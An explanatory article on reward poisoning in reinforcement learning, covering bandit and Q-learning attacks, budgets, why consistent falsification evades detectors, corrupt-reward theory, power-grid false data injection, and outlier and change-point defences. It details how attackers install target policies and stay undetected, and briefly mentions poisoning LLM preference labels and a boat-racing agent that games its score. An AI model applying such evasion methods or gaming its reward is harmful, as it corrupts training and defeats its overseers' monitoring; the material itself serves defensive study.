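# Detecting Falsified Rewards in the Training of AI Agents, and Why Consistent Falsification Is Hard to Spot

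## How agents learn from rewards and how rewards can be falsified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many rounds it shifts towards actions that earn more. A person can assign the reward, or another program can compute it. Engineers use the method to recommend products, steer robots and train language models. The agent's behaviour depends on the rewards being correct. Reward poisoning means deliberately altering rewards during training so that the agent learns a behaviour its owners did not want.

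### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting in which this can happen is the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after the slot machine. In each round, the agent picks one of a few actions, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward around a fixed average, which the agent does not know. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of a web platform choosing which advertisement to show. The platform earns money if the visitor clicks, but it does not know the click rates in advance. Showing the advertisement that has done best so far brings in reliable money, but the platform has to try the others to find out whether one of them is better.

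Regret measures how well an agent handles that trade-off. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines regret over T rounds as T times the average reward of the best arm, minus the sum of the average rewards of the arms the agent chose. An equivalent calculation takes the gap between each inferior arm's average reward and the best arm's, multiplies it by the number of times the agent chose that arm, and adds up the results. If one advertisement gets clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 3%, showing the worse one 1,000 times loses an expected 20 clicks.

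An agent that never stops choosing badly has regret that grows in proportion to T, or "linear" regret. Good algorithms keep regret to roughly the logarithm of T, which rises only by half between ten thousand rounds and a million. One classic algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has tried that arm, and picks the arm with the highest total. If an arm looks poor after a few tries, UCB soon tries it only rarely. Lykouris and colleagues point out that because UCB and its relatives base most of their decisions on a few early observations, an attacker can push them into linear regret by falsifying a small number of rewards.

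### States, policies and Q-learning

In most tasks, an action also changes the situation in which the agent acts next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. The discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. A bandit is the special case with one state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

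*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a corridor of five states as its running example. The agent can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The best policy is to move right from every state.

An agent can find such a policy by learning Q-values. The Q-value of a state-action pair, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent with correct Q-values needs nothing else: in each state it takes the action with the highest one. Q-learning estimates them from experience, without any model of the environment. Having taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

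$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest evidence, where the learning rate α is the weight on the evidence. The evidence is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. If the agent keeps trying every state-action pair and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the correct values. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020), whose results on falsified feedback are central to this subject, uses the same rule with costs instead of rewards, so it takes a minimum where the formula above takes a maximum.

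A false reward distorts the agent's Q-values through the update rule. Suppose the current estimate for an action in state s is 0.5, the reward is −0.1, the best next Q-value is 0.8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The update raises the estimate slightly, to 0.512. If somebody subtracts 1 from the reward before it reaches the agent, the update lowers the estimate to 0.412 instead. The error then spreads to the states that lead to s, because their updates use the Q-values of s. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, report that an attacker can achieve the intended result by falsifying the reward signal in only a small subset of states.

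Regret also applies in this richer setting. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward from the observed reward and defines regret as how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. The learner sees only observed rewards, so it cannot compute its own regret. The paper cites an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Its observed reward was high, but it lost every race. Nobody had attacked that agent, and the fault lay in a scoring rule that did not match what its designers wanted, but the training record of a poisoned agent can look just as good.

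### Where false rewards enter

The usual threat model puts the attacker between the environment and the learner. The environment produces a reward r, the attacker changes it to r + δ, and the learner updates on r + δ as if it were genuine. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, use the security term "man in the middle" for this. The attacker in this model doesn't alter states or actions, so the defender can trust the record of what happened and has to doubt only the rewards. A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists rewards as one of five possible targets, along with the environment, observations, actions and the policy itself.

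Analyses differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the environment and the learning algorithm and can read the agent's current Q-values. Rangi and colleagues assume one who sees each action before altering its reward but doesn't know the arms' true average rewards. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the attacker must choose the false rewards before the learner acts, knowing only the probability that it will pick each arm. This restriction makes some defences possible. Researchers often assume the attacker knows more than a real one would, because a defence that works against a well-informed attacker also works against one who knows less.

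A false reward can enter at several points, starting with the sensor. Huang and Zhu describe an autonomous vehicle whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who spoofs the GPS signal falsifies the distance and therefore the reward, so the vehicle learns to navigate incorrectly. The example fits the threat model exactly only if the vehicle locates itself by some other means, such as cameras. If GPS also supplies the state, the attacker has falsified both the state and the reward, and Huang and colleagues also use GPS spoofing as an example of an attack on state observations.

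Rewards travel from sensor to learner over a communication link, and Rangi and colleagues note that in web services an attacker who hijacks this link can delay, alter or delete them. Some agents learn from a file of past experience instead of live feedback. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a 2019 paper, shows that an attacker can force a chosen policy on such an agent just by editing the rewards in that file. Zhang and colleagues consider this easier than attacking a live learner, because the attacker has all the data at once. Huang and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which slight changes to the stored rewards were enough to send a vehicle to a position the attacker chose.

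People can also falsify rewards. Some language models are trained with rewards based on human raters' preferences between their answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats a malicious rater, who cannot change the answers but can mark the worse one as better, as arguably the most realistic attacker. Ordinary users can do similar harm. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, so that it looks unpopular and a competitor's is shown instead.

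Finally, the grader may be a program. Developers now fine-tune language models on rewards from automated checks of their answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies what happens when such a check sometimes accepts wrong answers, so that training rewards them along with correct ones. The flaw affects the learner in the same way whether it is a bug or someone planted it.

### What the attacker wants and what it costs

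Attacks in this literature are either targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack tries to make the agent behave in a particular way. In a bandit problem, the attacker wants the agent to pick one inferior arm, and *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) counts the attack as a success if the agent picks that arm in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. In a Markov decision process, the attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy, which may cover only the few states the attacker cares about. In the corridor of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker wants the agent to step left at the left-hand end and so keep walking into the wall. An untargeted attack aims to do general damage and succeeds if regret becomes linear. The aims overlap, because an agent that spends nearly all its time on an inferior arm also has linear regret.

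The contamination budget is the total amount of alteration over the whole training run:

$$C = \sum_{t} |\tilde r_t - r_t|$$

where r is the true reward in round t and r̃ the one the learner receives. Definitions differ a little. Lykouris and colleagues count the largest alteration to any arm in each round, including arms the agent did not pick; Rangi and colleagues also count the number of rounds the attacker interferes with. A cap on each single alteration, which Zhang and colleagues assume, is a separate restriction. An attacker may have a small budget and no cap, or a tight cap and no limit on the total.

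An attacker can succeed with a very small budget. Rangi and colleagues proved that an attacker can force linear regret on any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret, using contamination that grows only as the logarithm of T. The attacker leaves the rewards of the target arm alone and lowers the others. Because the agent learns efficiently, it soon settles on the target arm and rarely tries anything else, so the attacker rarely has to act again. They also proved that a successful attack on UCB requires contamination that grows at least this fast. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), however, identifies a class of decision processes in which forcing a given target policy takes a budget proportional to the length of training, even when the learner has no special protection.

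### Adaptive and consistent falsification

For detection, the most important distinction is between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker's changes to the reward depend on what the agent has learned so far, such as its current Q-values. In a non-adaptive attack, the changes depend only on the state, the action and the next state.

To the agent, a non-adaptive attack is consistent falsification, meaning that the false reward for a given state-action pair has the same value or comes from the same distribution throughout training. Huang and Zhu use a stricter version, in which the same state, action and next state always produce the same false reward. If the attacker adds a fixed amount to a naturally noisy reward, the false reward varies from visit to visit but its distribution stays the same, and for most purposes the two cases are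 equivalent. Accidental faults also tend to be consistent. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum whenever the robot stands there.

Consistent attacks can be much slower than adaptive ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that an adaptive attack can install its target policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, provided that the attacker targets few states and can make large alterations. A non-adaptive attack can need exponentially many steps, and they say that the restriction in Huang and Zhu's work "severely harms attack efficiency". But the result of a consistent attack is more predictable. Huang and Zhu proved that Q-learning still converges under such an attack, to exactly the Q-values that would be correct if the false rewards were true. A consistent attack is also fairly well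 concealed, which gives a defender more reason to worry than its speed does. The false rewards look like those of an untampered environment with different rewards, and a defender cannot tell the two apart from the reward record alone without some assumption about the true rewards or the attacker's aim.

Researchers use "stealthy" for different kinds of attack. Huang and Zhu use it for consistent falsification, and their definition doesn't refer to a detector. Wang and colleagues use it for an attack that gets past one particular detector, a homogeneity test, which checks whether an arm's rewards all seem to come from one distribution. They set a ceiling on the test's false alarm rate (5% in their experiments) and call an attack stealthy if the chance of detecting it is no higher than that ceiling. The stealthy attack they construct doesn't meet Huang and Zhu's definition, because the attacker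 recalculates the alteration to one of the arms each time the agent picks it.

Defences have lagged behind attacks, and in 2021 Huang and colleagues could find very few works on protecting reinforcement learning from reward poisoning. The existing defences are of five kinds. The first is to watch the reward record for anomalies, as Wang and colleagues do with their homogeneity test. The second is to use a learning method that limits the effect of false rewards, like the bandit algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues and of Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. The third is to limit the values a reward can take, which can restrict how much an attacker alters it. Zhang and colleagues proved that if alterations stay below a certain size, the agent eventually learns the right policy anyway. For the fourth, Banihashem, Singla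 and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker made the smallest change that would install the target policy. Only some true rewards are consistent with that assumption, and the agent can choose the policy that does best in the worst of those cases. The fifth is to check rewards against an independent source that the attacker cannot reach. Rangi and colleagues use occasional verified rewards, while Everitt and colleagues propose what they call decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another.

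## Why consistent falsification leaves no trace in the reward record

A consistent attacker leaves nothing irregular in the reward record for a defender to find. In the strict version that Huang and Zhu study, the whole attack is a fixed table with one false cost for each state-action-state triple. Q-values depend only on the average cost over the possible next states, so one entry per state-action pair is enough. Under this definition, the attacker can change any number of entries by any amount.

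### Why training still converges

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already worked out where Q-learning ends up under such an attack. Provided that the false costs are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the agent's estimates converge to the one table of Q-values that satisfies

$$\tilde Q^*(s,a) = \tilde c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{b}\tilde Q^*(s',b)$$

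for every state s and action a, where p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to s′. This is the ordinary equation for correct Q-values, with the false cost where the true one should be.

Their proof treats the right-hand side as an operation that turns any table of Q-values into a new one. If we apply it to two different tables and subtract the results, the false costs cancel because they are the same in both. Only the discounted future terms remain, and the largest gap between the tables shrinks at least by the factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a gap of 10 becomes at most 9, then at most 8.1, and so on towards zero. Every starting table therefore converges to the same table, which is the only one that satisfies the equation. Q-learning carries out this operation imperfectly, because it uses one sampled next state at a time instead of the average over all of them. But the sampling errors average out to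 zero, and the shrinking learning rate damps them.

This proof requires the cost table to stay the same from one visit to the next, but the costs in it don't have to be true. If an attacker keeps revising the table, the solution keeps changing and the guarantee no longer holds. Huang and Zhu proved a similar result for temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates the long-run cost of a given policy, so the behaviour isn't limited to Q-learning.

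The training run therefore looks successful to an engineer monitoring it. The estimates settle, the corrections to them average out to zero, and the policy stops changing. The attacker has reason to want this, since a target policy is of little use if the agent never settles on it.

Inspecting the finished agent doesn't help either. Huang and Zhu showed that each table of costs leads to a different table of final Q-values. Someone who knows the transition probabilities can therefore work backwards from the Q-values to the costs, but they will recover the false costs, which are already in the training record.

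Huang and Zhu remark that stealthy attacks are hard to detect, but their theorems are about what the agent learns and don't prove that the attack is undetectable. The case for undetectability is a separate statistical argument.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, A and B. The true reward for A is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. For B, it is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The attacker inverts A's rewards but not B's, so the agent sees 0 when A's true reward is 1, and 1 when it is 0. A now appears to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. The false reward varies from one try to the next, but its distribution never changes, so this is consistent falsification in the broader sense.

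Now imagine a second world, in which nobody interferes and A really does pay with probability 0.2. B is the same as before.

The record lists the actions taken and the rewards received. To get the probability of a particular record, we multiply two probabilities for each round, the chance that the agent would choose that action given everything earlier in the record, and the chance that the action would then yield that reward. The agent's choice depends only on its algorithm and what it has seen so far, so the chance of each choice is the same in both worlds. The chance of each reward is also the same, because A yields an apparent 1 with probability 0.2 in both worlds, and B with probability 0.4. For example, if A yields 0 twice and B then yields 1 and 0, the rewards contribute a factor of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.1536, whether or not there is an attacker.

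A detector is a rule for deciding which records set off an alarm. Each record has the same probability in both worlds, so an alarm does too. If the defender sets the detector to give false alarms 5% of the time, it will also catch the attack 5% of the time. Making it more sensitive raises both rates equally. Longer records and better statistical methods don't help, because the argument holds for records of any length and for any rule.

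Statisticians measure how far apart two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if they are identical. Koehler (2026), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, gives a formula for the divergence between the full records of two bandit problems under the same algorithm:

$$D(\text{record}, \text{record}') = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[N_i]\; D(\text{rewards}_i, \text{rewards}'_i)$$

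Here E[Nᵢ] is the expected number of times the agent picks action i in the first problem, and the last term is the divergence between that action's reward distributions in the two problems. Only differences in the rewards contribute to the total. If there are none, the total is zero however many rounds are played, and no test can do better than random guessing, as *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) points out.

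The same formula shows how much a little knowledge helps the defender. Suppose the defender knows that A should return a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. We now compare the attack with an honest world where A does so, and each try of A adds about 0.83 to the divergence. Under attack, the most likely result of five tries is four zeros and a one, which is 64 times as probable as it would be in the honest world. The defender would become suspicious almost at once, whereas without this knowledge no amount of data would reveal the attack.

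The agent learns to pick B, which earns it 0.4 less true reward per round than A would, or about 4,000 less over 10,000 rounds. In the record, the agent appears to have tried both actions, found the better one and stuck with it, which would be the right choice if the recorded rewards were true.

The agent can reduce its worst-case loss by hedging. If it always picks A, assuming that A's poor results are fake, it loses nothing under attack and 0.2 per round when the rewards are genuine. Picking A two-thirds of the time minimizes the worst-case loss, at about 0.13 per round in both cases. That is better than the 0.4 it would lose under attack by trusting the recorded rewards, but it means the agent also loses reward when there is no attack.

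The argument also holds for problems with many states. The probability of a record then includes the probability of each move from one state to the next. An attacker who falsifies only rewards doesn't change these transition probabilities, so they too are the same in both worlds.

### The corrupt-reward decision process

Everitt and colleagues put the problem in a general form that covers accidents as well as attacks. Their corrupt-reward decision process is a Markov decision process with one extra part, a corruption function C. In each state s, the function turns the true reward Ṙ(s) into the reward that the agent observes:

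$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

For the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 while the robot is in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged elsewhere. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state. This loses little generality, because a larger set of states can represent rewards that depend on actions. C doesn't change over time, so every corruption in the model is consistent.

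The agent knows only that its decision process belongs to some class, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it would have in any member of that class. Everitt and colleagues started with the broadest class, which combines every possible true reward function with every possible corruption function, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. They proved a No Free Lunch theorem for this class: every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

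The proof pairs each decision process μ with a mirror image μ⁻. In the mirror image, a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead, and the corruption function undoes the change before doing what it did in the original:

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The observed reward in the mirror image is therefore

$$C^-_s\big(\dot R^-(s)\big) = C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

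which is the observed reward in the original. This is the inversion of action A again, except that it now applies to every state. Because the observations are the same, any agent behaves the same way in both processes. Each step that earns r in one earns 1 − r in the other. If G is the true reward that an agent can expect to collect over t steps in μ, it can expect t − G in μ⁻.

Let M be the most true reward that any policy could collect in μ, and m the least. The most that any policy could collect in μ⁻ is then t − m, because the policy that does worst in μ does best in its mirror image. The agent's regrets in the two processes are

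$$M - G \quad\text{in } \mu, \qquad (t-m)-(t-G) = G-m \quad\text{in } \mu^-.$$

They add up to M − m whatever G is, so the larger is at least half of M − m. M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy in μ. Choosing μ to be the process in which M − m is largest completes the proof.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the robot in the shower. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for either. In one world, the true reward is 1 for baking and 0 for showering, and in a second world these values are swapped. If the robot spends k of its 100 steps in the shower, its regret is k in the first world and 100 − k in the second. The larger of the two is always at least 50, and the worst possible robot has a regret of 100.

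The theorem covers even extreme cases, such as worlds in which every good outcome is reported as a bad one. Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, since allowing all corruption functions removes any connection between observed and true rewards. Still, the theorem establishes that a defence against false rewards has to begin with an assumption about how observed and true rewards are related.

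### When only a few states are corrupt

An obvious assumption is that most of the rewards are genuine. Everitt and colleagues suppose that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built the robot and can vouch for its sensors, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They considered assuming a limit on the size of each error instead, but rejected this because their own examples, such as the boat circling in its lagoon, exceed such a limit.

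They also make the environment easy for the agent, which can get from any state to any other and stay in a state for as long as it likes. There are many good states. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2, at least three-quarters have at least 1/4, and so on.

Everitt and colleagues then consider two agents. One is an ordinary reinforcement learner that maximises observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that knows rewards may be corrupt. It starts with a probability for each decision process in the class, treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, and maximises expected true reward. The researchers proved (Theorem 16) that in some classes meeting all of these conditions, both agents do about as badly as possible, even with only a few corrupt states. With n risky states, the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n.

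For example, suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and two of them may be corrupt. The safe states all give just 0.1, so retreating to one doesn't help. The Bayesian agent visits every state and then chooses the one with the highest expected true reward. Perhaps its prior makes a perfect score suspicious, and it settles on the state that shows 0.9. The class contains a decision process with exactly the same observed rewards in which that state truly gives 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 truly gives 1. Only those two states are corrupt, and there are still enough good states to satisfy the conditions. Because the observed rewards are the same, the agent makes the same choice in this process and gets 0.9 less on every step than it could.

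A different prior wouldn't help the agent. If it preferred the state showing 1.0 or 0.7, the same construction would work with that state instead. If it preferred the state showing 0.1, no corruption would be necessary, because that state's true reward might be 0.1. The construction requires the agent to have a single favourite state. Everitt and colleagues note that nearly all priors meet this condition, though some very even ones leave a tie.

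This result describes the worst case and does not show that Bayesian agents usually fail. A Bayesian agent maximises expected true reward under its prior, so no agent can collect more on average over that prior. This may be good enough if the corruption comes from faulty sensors and the prior describes such faults reasonably well. It is much less reassuring against an attacker, who can choose which rewards to falsify and target the case the agent handles worst. In the example, an attacker who can predict which state the agent will settle on needs to falsify only two rewards.

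### Self-observing states

The Bayesian agent fails because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues attribute this to the fact that states in ordinary reinforcement learning are "self-observing", meaning that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Anything that distorts the reward there distorts every observation of it, so if a corrupt state shows a reward that is too high, the agent sees the same false reward when it returns.

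Averaging repeated observations removes errors that are random and average out to zero. If a reward is falsified the same way every time, the average error is not zero, so an agent that visits the state a thousand times gets a very precise estimate of the false reward instead of the true one.

Everitt and colleagues give a small example of how little such observations can rule out. There are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and it knows that at most one of these observations is corrupt. It can rule out only true rewards of 1 and 0, since both observations would then be false. The true rewards could still be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless because the second state is at least as good as the first in all three cases. With ten states and two possible corruptions, the ambiguity made the agent lose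 0.9 in reward per step.

One proposed solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state from another. It works only if the corruption is limited, because an agent can't distinguish a world in which no state is corrupt from one in which all states are corrupt in a matching way.

### What the argument assumes

The claim that no detector can work depends on the defender's ignorance. In the example with A and B, the attack is undetectable because the defender can't rule out that the rewards are honest and A gives a reward with probability 0.2. Any knowledge that rules this out makes the attack detectable. Knowing that A gives a reward more often than B would be enough, even without knowing A's exact probability.

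Even a vague expectation about the pattern of rewards can be enough to detect false ones. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that true rewards change gradually, so the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. They also assume that corruption is "spiky", meaning that each corrupt state breaks this rule more seriously than any genuine state does. Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule, then removes them one by one, starting with the worst, until the rest are consistent with each other. They prove that under these assumptions it finds every corrupt state and no others.

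The detection algorithm was tested on a five-by-five grid in which the true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges. Two corners showed a reward of 11 when the true value was 6. A standard learning algorithm went straight to one of these corners and collected an average true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm added, it collected 64, as much as when it trained on the true rewards, but it took about 1.8 times as many episodes to reach that level.

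The corrupt corners stood out because their neighbours had rewards of 6 and 7. If an attacker shifted the rewards of a whole region gradually, so that no two states' rewards differed by more than the distance between the states, the algorithm would find nothing to remove. The method therefore excludes some honest-looking worlds, but a consistent attacker can still imitate one of those that remain. Prior knowledge in general reduces the attacker's choice of false rewards in this way, and how much protection it gives depends on whether any of the remaining options are harmful.

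Franzmeyer and colleagues studied a case where the defender knows much more. The attacker falsifies a trained agent's observations, not its rewards, and the agent already knows what normal observations look like. The attacker can still avoid detection entirely, but only by reproducing the normal distribution of observations, which limits the attack. In their simplest example, the agent's average reward is 1 without an attack, 0 under an unrestricted attack and 1/6 under a perfectly undetectable one. An attacker who poisons the rewards of an agent learning from scratch doesn't face this restriction, because the agent doesn't yet know what normal rewards look like.

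A defender's knowledge of how rewards vary matters as much as knowledge of their averages. Suppose the attacker replaced every reward from A with a constant 0.2. The agent's estimate of A would be the same as before, but a defender who knew that payouts are always 0 or 1 would notice the first time the agent tried A. Falsification that meets Huang and Zhu's strict definition, with a single false cost for each triple, is therefore less stealthy than it sounds. The definition fits their model, in which the true cost is also fixed for each state and action, but in a noisy environment the attacker has to falsify the whole distribution convincingly.

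The attack also has to start at the beginning of training. If the attacker starts inverting A's results halfway through, the record will show A giving a reward 80% of the time in the first half and 20% in the second. That change would be unlikely if reward rates were fixed and nothing had been falsified.

Finally, the argument depends on the defender having no second source of information about the rewards. The vehicle with the spoofed GPS signal might be able to check its distance from the destination with its cameras. If that distance doesn't match the reward, something is wrong, even if the rewards have been consistent.

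### False readings in power grids

Engineers who run electricity grids have met a closely related problem. A control centre can't measure everything about the state of the grid directly, so it estimates the state from a large number of meters. In the simplified model that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analyse, the readings z depend on the state x through a matrix H, which describes how the grid is laid out, plus some measurement error e:

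$$z = Hx + e$$

The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then checks the size of the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. A faulty meter usually disagrees with the others and makes the residual larger. The engineers choose a threshold that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms, and if the residual exceeds it, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

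Liu and colleagues showed that this check fails if the false readings fit the model. Suppose that the errors an attacker adds to the readings are exactly those that a change of c in the state would have caused, namely Hc. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x.$$

The check gives the same result as before, so if the true readings passed, the false ones will too. The control centre sees an ordinary grid, but in a state the real grid isn't in. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) bases its definition of an undetectable attack on this idea, that an attack can go undetected if some normal operating condition would have produced the same measurements. A falsified reward table that matches an honest environment goes unnoticed for the same reason.

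Attacking the grid is harder, though. Liu and colleagues stress that the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is generally difficult to get. Physical laws also tie the meters to one another, so the attacker usually has to falsify several at once. In their simulations of a network with 1,122 meters, introducing a chosen error into a single variable required control of ten meters in most cases. Rewards for different actions are not tied together by physical laws, so in the example with A and B the attacker could change A alone.

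The same physical laws also make the grid easier to defend. The check that Liu and colleagues defeated uses measurements from one moment at a time. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed a detector that also uses how the grid's state changes over time. On a standard test network, falsifying as few as four measurements can get past the older check. They showed that their detector always catches an attack on the measurements in this network, provided that the control centre measures at least one voltage angle or generator angle exactly. One reliable measurement helps this much because the grid's equations connect it to all the others. By contrast, a defender who verifies the reward for A learns nothing about the reward for B, unless there is some further reason to think that the two are related.

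## Watching the reward stream for anomalies

Most published attacks on bandit algorithms don't falsify rewards consistently. They lower an arm's reward by whatever amount makes the target arm look better at that moment, so the rewards for one arm no longer seem to come from a single distribution. A defender can look for such irregularities with a little arithmetic on each reward. Monitoring doesn't require a trusted source of rewards, a guess about the attacker's aim, or any change to the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues point out that bandit algorithms designed to tolerate false rewards have higher regret as a result, whereas their own monitor has little effect on regret.

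Research on attacks has mostly ignored this defence. Wang and colleagues found that earlier studies of reward poisoning did not consider a learner with a detector. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) showed that a few fake interactions can badly mislead standard bandit algorithms, but its learner accepts all feedback unchecked. The paper leaves anomaly detection and audits of individual arms to future work. Attacks that succeed in such studies may do much worse against a learner that checks its rewards.

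Any monitor has to compare rewards with some baseline. Against consistent falsification, almost everything depends on where the baseline comes from.

### Outlier tests

The simplest monitor rejects individual rewards that are far from the usual range. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, tried this in a simulated radio network. Unlicensed users share a frequency band with licensed ones and send their signals through a panel of adjustable reflecting elements on a building. The agent controls the transmitter's beam and the panel, and its reward is essentially the unlicensed users' total data rate. The attacker monitors the agent's performance and, when it is good, flips the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1, so that good actions look bad.

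The defence calculates an initial mean and standard deviation from ten rewards collected before the attack. It then clips each new reward to between −2 and 2, and discards it if it is more than two standard deviations from the mean of recently accepted rewards. When the attacker inverted rewards, the undefended agent settled on a poor policy, while the defended agent kept a higher and steadier data rate. A stricter filter, with a limit of one standard deviation, also worked and did not seem to hinder normal learning. Tashman and Cherkaoui ran each experiment with ten random seeds and present the results as learning curves, but they do not report how many false rewards the filter caught or how many genuine ones it discarded. If genuine rewards followed a normal distribution, the stricter filter would discard about a third of them.

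This attack can be detected because the attacker reacts to the learner. The same action in the same state earns a positive reward when the agent has been doing badly and a negative one when it has been doing well. A defender who compares the two rewards can see that something other than the state and the action is affecting them. Any adaptive attack risks being detected this way. Inverting the reward is especially easy to spot here because the reward is a data rate, which can't be negative.

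Smaller changes are harder to catch. Suppose genuine rewards have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Inverting a typical reward gives −1.5, ten standard deviations from the mean. Multiplying it by 0.8 gives 1.2, only one standard deviation away, so it passes the two-deviation filter. Tashman and Cherkaoui report results for the filter only against inversion, although the scaling attack did more damage at one setting. In *When Critics Disagree* (2026), they study an attacker who alters rewards only occasionally, when the agent is most uncertain. They call this attack hard to detect but do not test any detector against it.

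Consistent falsification can get past the filter even more easily. If it starts with the first reward, the ten "clean" rewards are false too, and the filter treats false rewards as normal. The filter may fail even if those ten rewards are genuine, because it pools the rewards for all states and actions. In the earlier example, actions A and B have true averages of 0.8 and 0.4. If the agent tries them equally often, the overall mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Rewards of 0 and 1 are both within two standard deviations of the mean, so the filter would accept every reward from A even if an attacker inverted them all.

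### Change-point tests

A change-point test looks for the moment at which a series of observations starts to come from a different distribution. No single observation has to be unusual. One of the oldest such tests is CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page devised. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives a version that detects a rise in the average. The mirror image, for a fall, keeps a running score

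$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mu_0 - r_t - k\big),$$

which starts at zero. Here μ₀ is the normal average reward, r the latest reward and k a small allowance for noise. A disappointing reward raises the score and a good one lowers it, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the defender knows that A's normal average reward is 0.8, and sets k to 0.3 and the threshold to 5. A reward of 0 adds 0.5 to the score and a reward of 1 subtracts 0.5. While A's rewards are genuine, the score stays near zero, and a false alarm occurs on average once every 2.3 million tries or so. If an attacker starts inverting A's rewards, four tries in five raise the score, and the alarm sounds after about 16 tries.

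No other detector could do much better. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find the point where a language model's output starts to go wrong, sets out the classical limit on detection speed. If a detector gives a false alarm once in γ observations on average, its delay after a change is at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and keeping false alarms that rare requires ln γ units. For A, D is 0.83 and the formula gives about 18 tries. It is an approximation for large γ, so CUSUM's 16 tries don't contradict it.

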